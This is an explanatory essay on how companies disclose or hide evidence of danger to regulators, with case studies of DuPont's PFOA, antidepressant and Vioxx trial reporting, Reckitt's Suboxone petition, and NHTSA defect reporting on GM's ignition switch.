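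Companies have to report only information that they have or know about and need not search for more, according to the 2026 edition of the EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, a filing that justifies the duty's paperwork. Section 8(e) therefore does nothing about a firm that avoids testing. Nearly all notices come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests. Under the 1976 law, the EPA could test a chemical only when it had evidence of harm, and it relied on companies for much of that evidence.

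### What DuPont knew about PFOA

In 1951, DuPont began using PFOA, a detergent-like chemical also called C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. Rich (2016), in *The New York Times Magazine*, traced what the company learned about the chemical. In 1961, its researchers found that PFOA could enlarge the livers of rats and rabbits. In the 1970s, they found high concentrations of it in workers' blood. In 1981, the supplier, 3M, told DuPont that PFOA caused birth defects in rats.

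DuPont then examined the children of women who worked in its Teflon division and found eye defects in two of seven. According to company papers cited by the campaign group EWG, DuPont knew of two cases among five births by April 1981 and considered this about 100 times the national rate. There were too few births to show that PFOA caused the defects. The blood tests provided firmer evidence that PFOA had passed from at least one pregnant worker to her fetus, the first direct evidence that it crosses the human placenta, according to an enforcement memo that EPA (2013) put online.

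DuPont did not report the finding. It later argued that it had already given the EPA similar results from animals, and that the human data merely confirmed them without conclusively showing a substantial risk. The first argument has some force, because the law excuses companies from telling the EPA what it already knows, but the agency had no human data on the question. In the second, DuPont misread the law, which requires a report as soon as the evidence reasonably supports the conclusion that there is a substantial risk.

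The company also withheld evidence about drinking water. It learned in 1984 that PFOA had reached the local supply. In 1991 its scientists set an internal safety limit of one part per billion, and the company found three times that level in one district that year. In 1997 the EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under a waste permit. DuPont's reply left out the 1981 blood results. The company told Rich that it had volunteered health information over the years. As evidence, it sent him two letters to West Virginia agencies, both citing studies that cast doubt on a link between PFOA and health problems.

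In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2025) studied thousands of company documents that came out in litigation to examine why DuPont kept using PFOA. They focus on a 1984 meeting at which executives could have stopped using the chemical, kept using it with pollution controls, or kept using it without them. The executives chose the third option, and the company doubled production. DuPont insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so they expected trouble if anyone found out. Shapira and Zingales calculate that even if DuPont had foreseen a billion-dollar penalty, polluting without controls could still have been worthwhile if the chance of punishment seemed lower than 19%. They cannot tell what odds the executives had in mind, but argue that only a series of unlikely events exposed the company.

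### How the papers reached the EPA

One of those events was a telephone call from Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a landfill where DuPont had dumped 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA. He called Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, and Bilott sued DuPont in 1999. DuPont and the EPA commissioned a joint report from six veterinarians, three chosen by each side, who blamed the deaths on poor husbandry. DuPont had found an extraordinarily high concentration of PFOA in the creek where the cattle drank, but it did not disclose this in the report, and the EPA missed the most important fact even though it had chosen half of the experts.

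When Bilott came across PFOA and asked DuPont for its files on the chemical, the company refused. A court ordered DuPont to comply, and Bilott received more than 110,000 pages in discovery, some half a century old. On March 6, 2001, he sent a 972-page letter with exhibits to the EPA and other authorities. DuPont asked a federal court for a gag order to stop him from giving the government what he had found, but the court refused. The EPA learned of the placenta finding almost twenty years late, from a private lawyer who had been investigating cattle deaths.

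### The 2005 settlement

In July 2004 the EPA filed a complaint against DuPont. The case grew to eight counts, seven of them under section 8(e). In December 2004 and January 2005 DuPont sent the agency 41 boxes of documents. The EPA already had most of the contents, but officials found three unreported rat studies from 1997.

The settlement memo lists the possible fines for hiding the placenta finding. Their size depended on two legal disputes. DuPont was ready to argue that its silence had not directly disrupted the EPA's work, and in such cases the agency's policy was to divide the daily fine by thirty. DuPont could also argue that the law allowed fines only for the five years before the complaint. The last row below applies both reductions.

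| Outcome in court | Maximum fine for the placenta finding |
|---|---|
| EPA wins both disputes | $183.8 million |
| Fines cover only the last five years | $16.6 million |
| Silence did not directly disrupt the EPA's work | $6.1 million |
| DuPont wins both disputes | about $0.55 million |

The EPA believed it would win, but no judge had ever imposed the full daily fine under section 8(e). The agency settled all eight counts for $10.25 million and DuPont's promise to spend $6.25 million on research and school chemistry projects. DuPont did not have to admit liability. EPA (2005) called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any environmental law.

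The fine was small compared with the profits from PFOA. In its comment on the case, EWG, which had petitioned the EPA to act against DuPont, estimated that Teflon and related products made several hundred million dollars a year in profit. Even if the profit was only $200 million a year, the whole $16.5 million settlement equals about one month of it. DuPont's larger payments came from lawsuits, and Shapira and Zingales date the first significant payments to 33 years after the 1984 decision. They calculate that a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was worth only $100 million in 1984.

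A bigger fine would not necessarily have made DuPont report. Harsher penalties can give companies more reason to suppress information, so Shapira and Zingales would prefer measures that reveal it. One is an environmental version of the *qui tam* lawsuit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money recovered.

### An amnesty for overdue studies

Fines that grow every day also discourage a company from owning up late. At $25,000 a day, a firm that confesses it should have reported a study ten years ago faces a fine of up to $91 million. If it thinks it has a 5% chance of being discovered, its expected fine for staying silent is less than $5 million. Around 1990, chemical companies told the EPA that its penalties deterred them from searching their old files.

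In February 1991 the EPA offered companies fixed, capped fines through the Compliance Audit Program. A company that joined would search its files for overdue studies and pay $15,000 for each one about effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. In return, the company waived its right to a hearing and agreed that each study it submitted counted as a violation. The EPA could still impose its normal penalties for a reportable study that the company held back. The agency later moved the deadline for submissions from October 1991 to February 28, 1992 (EPA, 1991).

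The cap made it cheap to hand over a large archive. A company reached $1 million with its 167th animal study and paid nothing for any study after that, so it had little reason to hide further violations.

The program brought in about 10,500 notices from 123 companies, or about 85 each, according to the 2013 edition of EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. EPA received 19,250 notices between January 1977 and November 2013, so reporting outside the program produced about 8,750 notices from the whole industry in almost 37 years, fewer than the 123 companies submitted under the program. Companies seem to have withheld more reportable studies than they submitted in the law's first fourteen years.

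That probably overstates how often companies broke the law. Because companies paid little per study and the total was capped, a cautious lawyer would have submitted doubtful studies along with clear violations. Some companies also said that the EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, which the agency denied. But the count leaves out companies that never joined and anything that participants missed or held back. In its enforcement cases, the EPA had found companies wrongly dismissing serious results after weighing them against other evidence.

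DuPont joined the program and settled under it in October 1996, but the EPA did not receive the placenta finding until Bilott sent it more than four years later. The program also weakened the agency's later case against DuPont. While it was running, the EPA suspended part of its guidance on chemicals in the environment and issued a string of amendments and waivers. An EPA lawyer quoted in FloorDaily's *DuPont and EPA at Odds over Teflon Chemistry* called the agency's guidance from the period "fuzzy" and "a big gift to the industry". DuPont argued that these changes excused it from reporting the contaminated drinking water. The judge wrote that she had "great difficulty making sense" of the documents, and the EPA limited its drinking-water claim to the years before the 1996 settlement.

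### What happened to the notices

Officials did not always act on the evidence once they had it. The EPA learned from Bilott's papers in 2001 that DuPont's own limit for PFOA in drinking water was one part per billion. In 2002, a team set up under a state order chose a screening level of 150 parts per billion for water near the plant, which was 150 times DuPont's limit and stayed in place for about four years. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* records that the level fell as the science developed, to 0.5 parts per billion in 2006, 0.4 in 2009 and 0.07 in 2017.

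GenX, the chemical that replaced PFOA, exposed the same weakness, although this time DuPont did report. Between 2006 and 2013 the company sent the EPA 16 notices about GenX, whose effects in laboratory animals included cancer and reproductive problems. The notices were in a public database, but The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021) says the EPA appeared to be unaware of them. The agency published its toxicity assessment of GenX in October 2021 and based it largely on those notices. In the meantime, GenX had entered the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

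The EPA gives every notice a quick screening to decide whether it needs more attention. This is not a risk assessment, and the screeners do not consider other studies of the same chemical. Two EPA scientists told The Intercept that the notices went into "a black hole". The agency disputed this and said its staff reviewed every one.

For a time, outsiders could not easily read the notices in the EPA's place. The agency posted 481 notices in its public database, ChemView, in 2017 and 569 in 2018. Between January 2019 and November 2021, it received at least 1,240 and posted one. According to SEJ's *EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Data on Chemical Risks*, outsiders had to visit the EPA's headquarters in Washington to read the rest. The two scientists said that the agency had also left the new notices out of the databases its risk assessors used most, so the assessors may have reached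 wrong conclusions about some chemicals.

People disagree about why the posting stopped. The EPA blamed a shortage of money and staff. A lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice suspected that chemical companies had lobbied for secrecy, but The Intercept reported no direct evidence of this. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Resumes Posting Chemical Risk Data to Agency Website* (2022) attributes the stoppage to the retirement of the employee who updated the database. The agency also moved some of the people who had been posting notices onto a project to build an online tool that let companies track their own applications. An advocacy group, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, sued for the records in January 2022, and the EPA was posting notices again by February 3.

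By mid-December 2025 the total had reached 25,222 notices. Companies sent an average of 552 a year from 2022 to 2024, more than twice the ordinary rate between 1977 and 2013. These notices came from only about 35 companies a year. The EPA says it now uploads notices to ChemView unless the company claims confidentiality. Its guidance is more than twenty years old, and 3M complained that parts of it were confusing or out of date. The agency agreed and promised a new draft for public comment in 2026.

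### Similar duties for consumer products and nuclear parts

Two other American laws require companies to report evidence of danger before an accident happens. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act covers makers, importers, distributors and retailers of consumer goods. A nuclear safety regulation, 10 CFR Part 21, covers companies that build, run or supply nuclear facilities. Carmakers have their own reporting duties.

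| | Chemicals: section 8(e) | Consumer products: section 15(b) | Nuclear parts: 10 CFR Part 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | Information that reasonably indicates a defect or violation that could create a substantial safety hazard |
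| Deadline | 30 calendar days | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate | 2 days after a director or responsible officer learns of it, after up to 60 days to evaluate |
| Reader | EPA, and the public unless the company claims confidentiality | Consumer Product Safety Commission, which usually may not publish the report | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and usually the public |
| Penalty | Civil fines for each day, and criminal penalties | Civil fines for each violation, with a cap on a related series, and criminal penalties | Civil fines on directors and officers who knowingly fail to report |

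Chemical companies have the longest fixed deadline for reporting, which makes sense for chemicals that cause harm slowly but would be dangerous for a product like a faulty heater. The nuclear rule penalizes individual managers. Shapira and Zingales found that by the time news about PFOA emerged, DuPont's decision-makers from the 1980s had died, retired or escaped blame. A personal fine would have given those managers more to lose, but only if they had expected the EPA to find out while they could still pay.

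### How much risk is "substantial"?

All three laws rely on the word "substantial", and none gives a number for it. A vague standard is useful when officials cannot list every danger in advance. If the EPA required a report only when tumors doubled, for example, a company whose rats showed a 90% increase would not have to report it.

The drawback is that the company decides what its own evidence means. The EPA says its detailed guidance on reporting has no legal force, so only the statute binds companies. Violations are therefore hard to punish, because a court may refuse to fine a company that had no fair notice of what the law required. In the DuPont case, the agency worried about fair notice over the drinking water and about unclear guidance on the inhalation studies. When a company's engineers or scientists disagree about a result, a vague standard gives managers a respectable reason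 to side with whoever thinks it is harmless.

Vagueness can also produce too many reports. The EPA estimates that a notice takes a company about 50 hours and costs about $5,000, while failing to file one can cost millions, so a careful firm will report doubtful results. A careless or cynical firm could bury one alarming study among dozens of trivial ones. If officials responded by raising the threshold for reporting, they would lose early warnings that prove nothing by themselves, such as the seven births at DuPont.

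Volume, however, does not seem to be the EPA's main problem. The agency receives about two notices per working day, and it missed the danger of GenX despite 16 notices from DuPont over seven years. It budgets only about 4,000 staff hours a year for the program, or roughly seven hours per notice, including filing, answering companies' questions and posting the results online. The program costs the government about $500,000 a year, so doubling the time for every notice would cost about another $500,000 a year, roughly a twentieth of DuPont's 2005 fine.

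## Medicines: unpublished drug trials and an exaggerated danger

A chemical company that has never tested its product may have nothing to report to the EPA, while a drug company must test its product before it can sell it. The FDA therefore sees much more evidence than most regulators do, but for many years doctors saw little of the unfavorable evidence.

### What a drug company must show

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must convince the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. The company pays for the trials and submits the results. The FDA refuses approval if it has too little information to judge the drug's safety, as it explained in a 2013 letter attached to the FTC's *Petition of the Federal Trade Commission for an Order* (2014). Silence therefore counts against the company by law, whereas in the unraveling argument it does so only if buyers are suspicious.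 The cost of the trials may also deter companies that doubt their own drug.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) describes how the FDA limits what a company can do with an unwelcome result. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in its application. The trial's protocol states in advance what the company will measure and how it will analyze the data. After the trial, the company must report the results obtained by those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis. A company that planned to measure depression after eight weeks cannot switch to sleep quality after six because the drug did better on that measure.

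Doctors learn about drugs from medical journals, which for a long time had no such rules. A company could send ten trials to the FDA and publish only the five it liked.

### The missing antidepressant trials

Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to measure the difference. They collected the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article about each trial. When they found none, they asked the company. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests, which few doctors would have made before prescribing.

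| FDA's judgment | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgment | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A trial was positive if the drug beat a placebo on the main outcome named in the protocol. Most "questionable" trials failed on that outcome but did well on several others. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51 (94%). The FDA counted 38 of 74 trials as positive (51%).

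Eleven articles reported unsuccessful trials as successes. In each trial, the drug did not do significantly better than the placebo on the planned outcome, so the article featured a different result. Nine of the articles left out the planned result altogether. A favorable result is easy to find if a trial measures enough outcomes. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on any one outcome, it has about a 40% chance of looking effective on at least one of ten unrelated outcomes.

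The articles also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues calculated an effect size for each trial, which is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients' results vary). The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, the apparent benefit would rise from about 2.5 points to 3.3.

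According to the FDA's data, the trials published in journals had an average effect of 0.37, and the unpublished ones 0.15. More than half of the inflation therefore came from leaving trials out, and the rest from how the articles reported the published trials.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had turned them down. Their study measured the drugs' benefits, so it does not show that anyone hid a danger. But doctors have to weigh a drug's side effects against its benefits. In separate work, the group found that articles about these trials often reported serious side effects incompletely. The FDA had the negative trials when it approved the drugs, so it was not misled in the same way.

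Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). Journal articles inflated the average effect size by 0.05, half as much as for the older drugs. The inflation was roughly zero when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, and they found no distortion for the two newest drugs.

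Six of the eight other negative trials never appeared in a journal. The last two tested the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, and the company published them only as a combined analysis with a positive result. It got that result by changing how it handled patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues combined the same two trials using the planned method, the drug's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

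### How Merck counted deaths in the Vioxx trials

The way a trial's analysis handles patients who drop out can also hide a danger, even from a regulator that receives the data. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Three years earlier, the company was testing whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease.

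Researchers commonly count deaths in such a trial in one of two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every death among the people assigned to each group, whether or not they kept taking their pills. An on-treatment analysis counts only deaths that occur while people are taking the pills or shortly after they stop. Suppose 30 of 1,000 people assigned to a drug die, 12 of them long after they stopped taking it, and 15 of 1,000 people assigned to a placebo die, three of them long after stopping. The intention-to-treat analysis gives 30 deaths against 15, so the drug appears to double the risk. The on-treatment analysis gives 18 against 12, a difference small enough to dismiss as chance.

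Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal examined Merck documents disclosed in lawsuits and published their findings in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2008. They reported that in April 2001, Merck's internal intention-to-treat analysis of two Alzheimer's trials showed that patients on Vioxx were dying at about three times the rate of patients on a placebo. In July, Merck sent the FDA an on-treatment analysis, in which 2.7% of the Vioxx patients and 1.6% of the placebo patients had died. It did not send the April analysis at that time.

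On-treatment analysis makes it easier to see side effects that end when the patient stops taking the drug, but it works badly when a drug does lasting damage or makes people ill enough to stop taking it before they die. The FDA noticed that something might be wrong and questioned Merck about the safety data in December 2001. It would have had a much stronger reason to act if it had known that Merck's own analysts had found a threefold difference.

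Merck's choice of cutoff dates also made Vioxx's heart risk look smaller in a large trial that compared it with the painkiller naproxen. The company stopped counting heart attacks about a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, which Vioxx was supposed to reduce. The article published in 2000 listed 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen. It left out three more heart attacks among Vioxx patients after the cutoff, which would have raised the Vioxx total to 20, although the FDA had those cases.

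### Trial registration and missing results

Outsiders could not count the missing trials without a public list of the trials that companies had started. The US government opened one, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but registration was slow at first. In 2004 a group of medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. The next year, the number of registrations rose by 73% in five months. In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and required the organizations running them to post results.

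Registration removes the ambiguity Dye identified, where a manager hiding bad news looks the same as one who has none. Once a trial is registered with a planned outcome and an end date, anyone can see if its result is overdue or if an article focuses on a different outcome from the one planned.

The results are generally due one year after the trial ends. They include figures for the planned outcomes and for side effects, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026). Phase 1 trials, the early tests that usually involve few people, are exempt.

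The FDA (2026) found no submitted results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely required to report them and past their deadline. On March 30, 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials. The FDA can fine them up to $10,000 a day, but according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, the agency's records show no such fine in the last five years. By 2022, it could have collected more than $5 billion in fines.

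The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies suppress unfavorable results far too often. The 29.6% figure does not prove this, because it covers both good and bad results and includes publicly funded researchers, some of whom may have neglected the paperwork. It does show how much enforcement matters. A company that withholds required evidence from the FDA may not get its drug approved, but a company that leaves its entry on the public list blank has so far lost almost nothing.

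Even so, Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to give the 2007 law and other policy changes much of the credit for the more honest reporting of newer antidepressants, though they add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had the same effect.

### How Reckitt warned against its own tablets

Drug companies can also profit by making a danger look worse than it is. Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, contains buprenorphine, which is itself an opioid and can kill a small child. The FDA approved Suboxone tablets in 2002 for Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals, a subsidiary of the British consumer goods company Reckitt. Reckitt spun it off in 2014, and it is now called Indivior.

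The company's exclusive right to sell the tablets ended in October 2009, when annual sales exceeded $700 million. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2019), generic versions typically take more than 80% of a brand's sales within six months. At the 2009 rate, the company would lose more than $560 million a year.

In September 2010, before any generic Suboxone tablet reached the market, the company launched a film that dissolves under the tongue. The film contained the same drugs, and its patent was due to last until 2023. US pharmacists can usually substitute a generic tablet for a brand-name tablet, but they could not substitute one for the film. Generic companies therefore had little chance of selling to patients who switched to the film.

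The film came in sealed single-dose pouches and the tablets in bottles. On September 18, 2012, the company told the FDA that it would stop selling the tablets because of the danger to children. A week later it filed a citizen petition, a formal request that the agency act or refrain from acting. The company asked the FDA to reject any buprenorphine product for addiction that lacked child-resistant single-dose packaging or a targeted education program about the risk to children. It also asked the FDA not to approve any generic Suboxone until the agency had decided whether the company was discontinuing its tablets for safety reasons.

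The last request could have blocked the competition completely. A generic company shows that its product is equivalent to an approved drug and relies on the FDA's earlier finding that the drug is safe, instead of repeating the original safety trials. If the FDA had agreed that Reckitt's own tablets left the market because they were unsafe, generic companies could no longer have relied on that finding in their applications.

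The petition relied on a new study of accidental exposure among children under six. The study found that from late 2009 to early 2012, the rate was 7.8 times as high for Suboxone-type tablets as for the film. Tim Baxter, the medical director who signed the petition, certified that the company had first learned of this evidence on September 15, ten days before filing. When critics questioned the timing, he replied that it had followed the new data, according to the HMP Global Learning Network.

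### What the FDA found

The FDA denied the petition on February 22, 2013, and approved two generic versions of the tablets the same day. In its letter, the agency treated the danger to children as real. It estimated that accidental swallowing of buprenorphine had sent about 3,000 children under six to US emergency rooms in 2010 and 2011. But the number of accidents was already falling, and the company had no evidence that packaging was the reason. According to its summary, the study could not determine whether it was.

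Other explanations were at least as plausible. The FDA required stronger warnings and counseling for patients on the film from August 2010 but did not approve a matching program for the tablets until December 2011. For much of the study period, film patients therefore heard more about the danger than tablet patients did.

The agency also read reports of 187 accidents to see whether single-dose packaging would have helped. A child who opens such a package may get only one dose. In 112 of the 131 reports that gave an amount, the child had swallowed at most one tablet or film. Some patients split their doses or kept them outside the original packet, so the packaging gave no protection. The FDA still encouraged companies to use single-dose packs, and it referred the question of a packaging standard to the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

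Reckitt's own conduct weakened its case. Outside experts had told it in December 2006 that nearly a third of the buprenorphine exposures reported to poison centers involved children under six. After the first report of a child's death, in June 2010, the company kept selling tablets in bottles for more than two years, although it sold them in single-dose packs abroad. In August 2012, a few weeks before the petition, it told the FDA that its safety program was working and needed no changes. The agency wrote that the timing of the announcement, so close to the expected arrival of generics, "cannot be ignored".

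The FDA may reject a petition outright if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid issue on its face. The agency chose not to use that power here and referred the complaints about Reckitt's conduct to the FTC, which polices unfair competition. Reckitt stopped distributing the tablets in March 2013. That June, the FDA concluded in *Determination That SUBOXONE (Buprenorphine Hydrochloride and Naloxone Hydrochloride) Sublingual Tablets* (2013) that the company had not withdrawn them for reasons of safety or effectiveness.

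### What the company admitted

The FTC demanded Reckitt's documents in June 2013, and the company claimed attorney-client privilege over about 37,000 of them. When the FTC objected, Reckitt handed over about 13,000, including news articles and final contracts with other companies. The FTC went to court for more in August 2014 and brought its case against the parent company five years later.

The FTC alleged in its complaint that the company had invented a "safety story" to move patients to the film. It said that the FDA had already rejected the safety claim and warned that the film might be the more dangerous form. The company had also raised the price of the tablets and sold the film for less, though it cost more to make. By the time generic tablets arrived, 85% of Suboxone prescriptions were for the film.

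In July 2019, the parent company agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle the government's civil and criminal investigations, including $50 million to the FTC. iNFOnews' *Reckitt Benckiser pays $1.4 billion in opioid settlement* reported that the company said it had "acted lawfully at all times". A year later, Indivior's companies agreed to pay $600 million, including $10 million to the FTC. The FTC sent most of the combined $60 million it received to 51,875 buyers of Suboxone.

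The criminal conviction was much narrower than the petition. In October 2012, the company sent false figures to the Massachusetts Medicaid program, which insures people on low incomes. The figures gave the film the lowest rate of accidental exposure among children of any buprenorphine drug in the state. Soon afterwards, the program agreed to cover the film for patients with children under six. A subsidiary, Indivior Solutions, pleaded guilty to a felony over these statements, according to the Department of Justice's *Indivior Solutions Pleads Guilty To Felony Charge*. Indivior's former chief executive, Shaun Thaxter, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, and a court also sentenced Baxter for failing to prevent an employee he supervised from making the false claims.

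| Conduct | Legal outcome |
|---|---|
| False figures sent to Massachusetts Medicaid | Indivior Solutions admitted this in its guilty plea |
| Claims elsewhere that the film was safer for children | The government alleged that these were false; the companies settled with no finding of liability |
| Petition telling the FDA that the tablets were unsafe | The government alleged that this was a fraudulent attempt to delay generics; the companies settled with no finding of liability |
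| Raising the price of the tablets and then withdrawing them to force patients to switch | The FTC alleged an unlawful scheme; the companies settled with no finding of liability |

No court decided whether the petition was dishonest, but there is strong evidence that it exaggerated the case for new packaging. The FDA examined the claim before anyone sued and found that the data did not support it. The settlements are weaker evidence because they also covered allegations that the company had promoted Suboxone to doctors who were prescribing it improperly. They totaled about $2 billion, nearly three years of tablet sales at the 2009 rate.

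### Why a costly rule can be profitable

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explain how a company can gain from a rule that raises costs across its whole industry. The traditional way to hurt a competitor, selling below cost until it gives up, loses money at first and may never pay off. Raising a competitor's costs can pay immediately, even if the competitor stays in business, because a firm with higher costs sells less and charges more. They mention mandatory product standards, which can shut out rivals at almost no cost to the company that wants the standards.

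They consider a dominant firm that competes with many small ones. A new rule raises the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) by M and the dominant firm's average cost by A. The dominant firm is sure to gain if

M ÷ [1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × r)] > A.

Here s is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by e% and the small firms increase production by r%. The left side is the amount by which the dominant firm can raise its price without losing any sales.

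Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, r is 2 and the rule adds $10 to the small firms' costs. If customers barely respond to price (e = 0.2), the dominant firm can charge $8 more, and it gains if its own costs rise by less than that. If e is 2, it can charge only about $2.90 more. Medicines are probably closer to the first case, since patients need them and insurers often pay.

A packaging rule would have cost Reckitt very little, because its film already came in single-dose pouches. The makers of generic tablets would have had to develop new packaging, which Reckitt said it had tried and failed to do for its own American tablets. In the model, the small firms are already selling, but Salop and Scheffman note that a large enough increase in costs can also keep new competitors out.

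### Bootleggers, Baptists and warnings that may be true

A company that wants regulation to raise its competitors' costs usually asks officials to protect the public, and it often has sincere allies. The economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), named this alliance after two groups that benefited from or believed in laws against selling alcohol. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the laws closed down their legal competitors. Yandle, who had worked at the FTC, concluded, as Stigler had, that businesses often want regulation. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 5093* (2025), he adds that a carefully designed rule can shield businesses from competition while the public believes it serves only the common good.

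Reckitt's motive could not show that bottles of tablets were safe around children, just as the bootlegger's profit is not evidence about whether alcohol is harmful. A company's warning can be true even when the company gains from it, and a company may look harder for a danger when it would profit from finding one.

The motive reduces how much officials learn from the warning alone. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious. A company with nothing to gain would warn them 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 10% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise their estimate to 69%. A company that profits from the alarm might warn them 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 80% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise their estimate only to 22%. The estimate still rises, so officials would also be wrong to treat the warning as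 proof that the danger is fake.

Officials can learn more from what the company did before the warning became profitable. A safety claim is usually more believable when the company withdraws the product, because companies seldom give up sales over a danger they have made up. Reckitt's withdrawal of its tablets was weak evidence that they were dangerous, because most patients had already switched to the film and generics were about to take many of the remaining sales.

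Officials should also judge the danger separately from the proposed remedy. The FDA accepted that buprenorphine was hurting children but found too little evidence for a packaging requirement that would have mainly burdened Reckitt's competitors. It could judge the two separately because it had hospital records, poison-center data and reports from foreign regulators that Reckitt did not control. Officials have far fewer independent records when critics accuse AI developers of exaggerating the dangers of their own models.

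The FDA's rules already required Baxter to certify that the petition included the unfavorable evidence the company knew about. The FTC's settlement with Indivior is stricter. If Indivior files another petition about a drug, it must tell the FTC and give both agencies all the relevant studies and data at the same time.

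## Cars: defect reports and falsified tests

FDA statisticians recheck drug companies' raw data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, also receives a lot of data from the companies it regulates. But it held evidence of a fatal defect in General Motors (GM) cars for more than a decade without recognizing it.

### What carmakers report and who reads it

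In 2000, after Firestone tires failed on Ford vehicles and caused fatal crashes, Congress passed the TREAD Act, which let NHTSA demand early warning of possible defects. Carmakers report every quarter whether or not they think anything is wrong, while chemical companies must report when they find evidence of a substantial risk.

According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), carmakers send NHTSA the number of consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and dealers' reports they received about each vehicle system. NHTSA can't trace these counts to a particular vehicle without asking for more information. Carmakers also send a record of every death or injury claim, and copies of field reports from non-dealer sources, such as a company employee who describes a fault. They must pass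 on service bulletins and tell NHTSA about recalls of similar cars abroad.

A carmaker sorts its data into 24 categories, such as steering or air bags, but a car may have more than 15,000 components. A carmaker could report a faulty air bag part inside a seat under air bags, seats or electrical system. When companies asked which category to use, NHTSA's analysts let them decide. Some companies avoided the word "fire" in field reports and wrote "strange odor" instead.

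NHTSA ran four statistical tests on the counts and used a text filter to choose which field reports its staff would read. The inspector general found that NHTSA had not worked out what the statistical tests would show if no car had a defect. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of flagging a count when there is no defect, and NHTSA applies it to 24 categories for each of 200 models. The test will flag about 48 of the 4,800 counts even if every car is sound, and an analyst who doesn't know this can't tell whether 60 flags are alarming.

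NHTSA relied mainly on complaints drivers sent it directly, which reached nearly 78,000 in 2014. One employee read them all, about 330 each working day, and spent half the day on other duties. In an eight-hour day, that left about 44 seconds per complaint. The employee passed about 10% to eight specialists and set the rest aside.

NHTSA could inspect carmakers' records to check their reports, but it had never done so. The head of its defects office said the agency relied on the "honor system". One carmaker left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports. NHTSA staff had asked the company about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company confessed in October 2014.

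### What GM's engineers knew

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars could slip out of the "run" position if the driver's knee brushed the keys. The engine then stopped, the car lost its power steering and power brakes, and the air bags stopped working.

Ray DeGiorgio, a GM engineer, approved the ignition switch for production in 2002. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, found that DeGiorgio knew at the time that the switch did not meet the company's specification. Valukas found no one else who had received the test results and knew before 2013 that the switch was below specification, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* reports that DeGiorgio complained in an email about "the switch from hell" and signed off on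 a change that replaced it in 2006.

Other engineers knew about the stalling. By 2004 a Cobalt had stalled on a GM test track when the driver's knee grazed the key fob. But nobody at GM treated the switch as a safety problem for 11 years, according to CBS News' *Engineer's "switch from hell" began GM recall woes*. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, describes a GM review committee that brought together engineers from different vehicle systems so they would notice when a fault in one system affected another. The committee did not connect the loose key to the disabled air bag.

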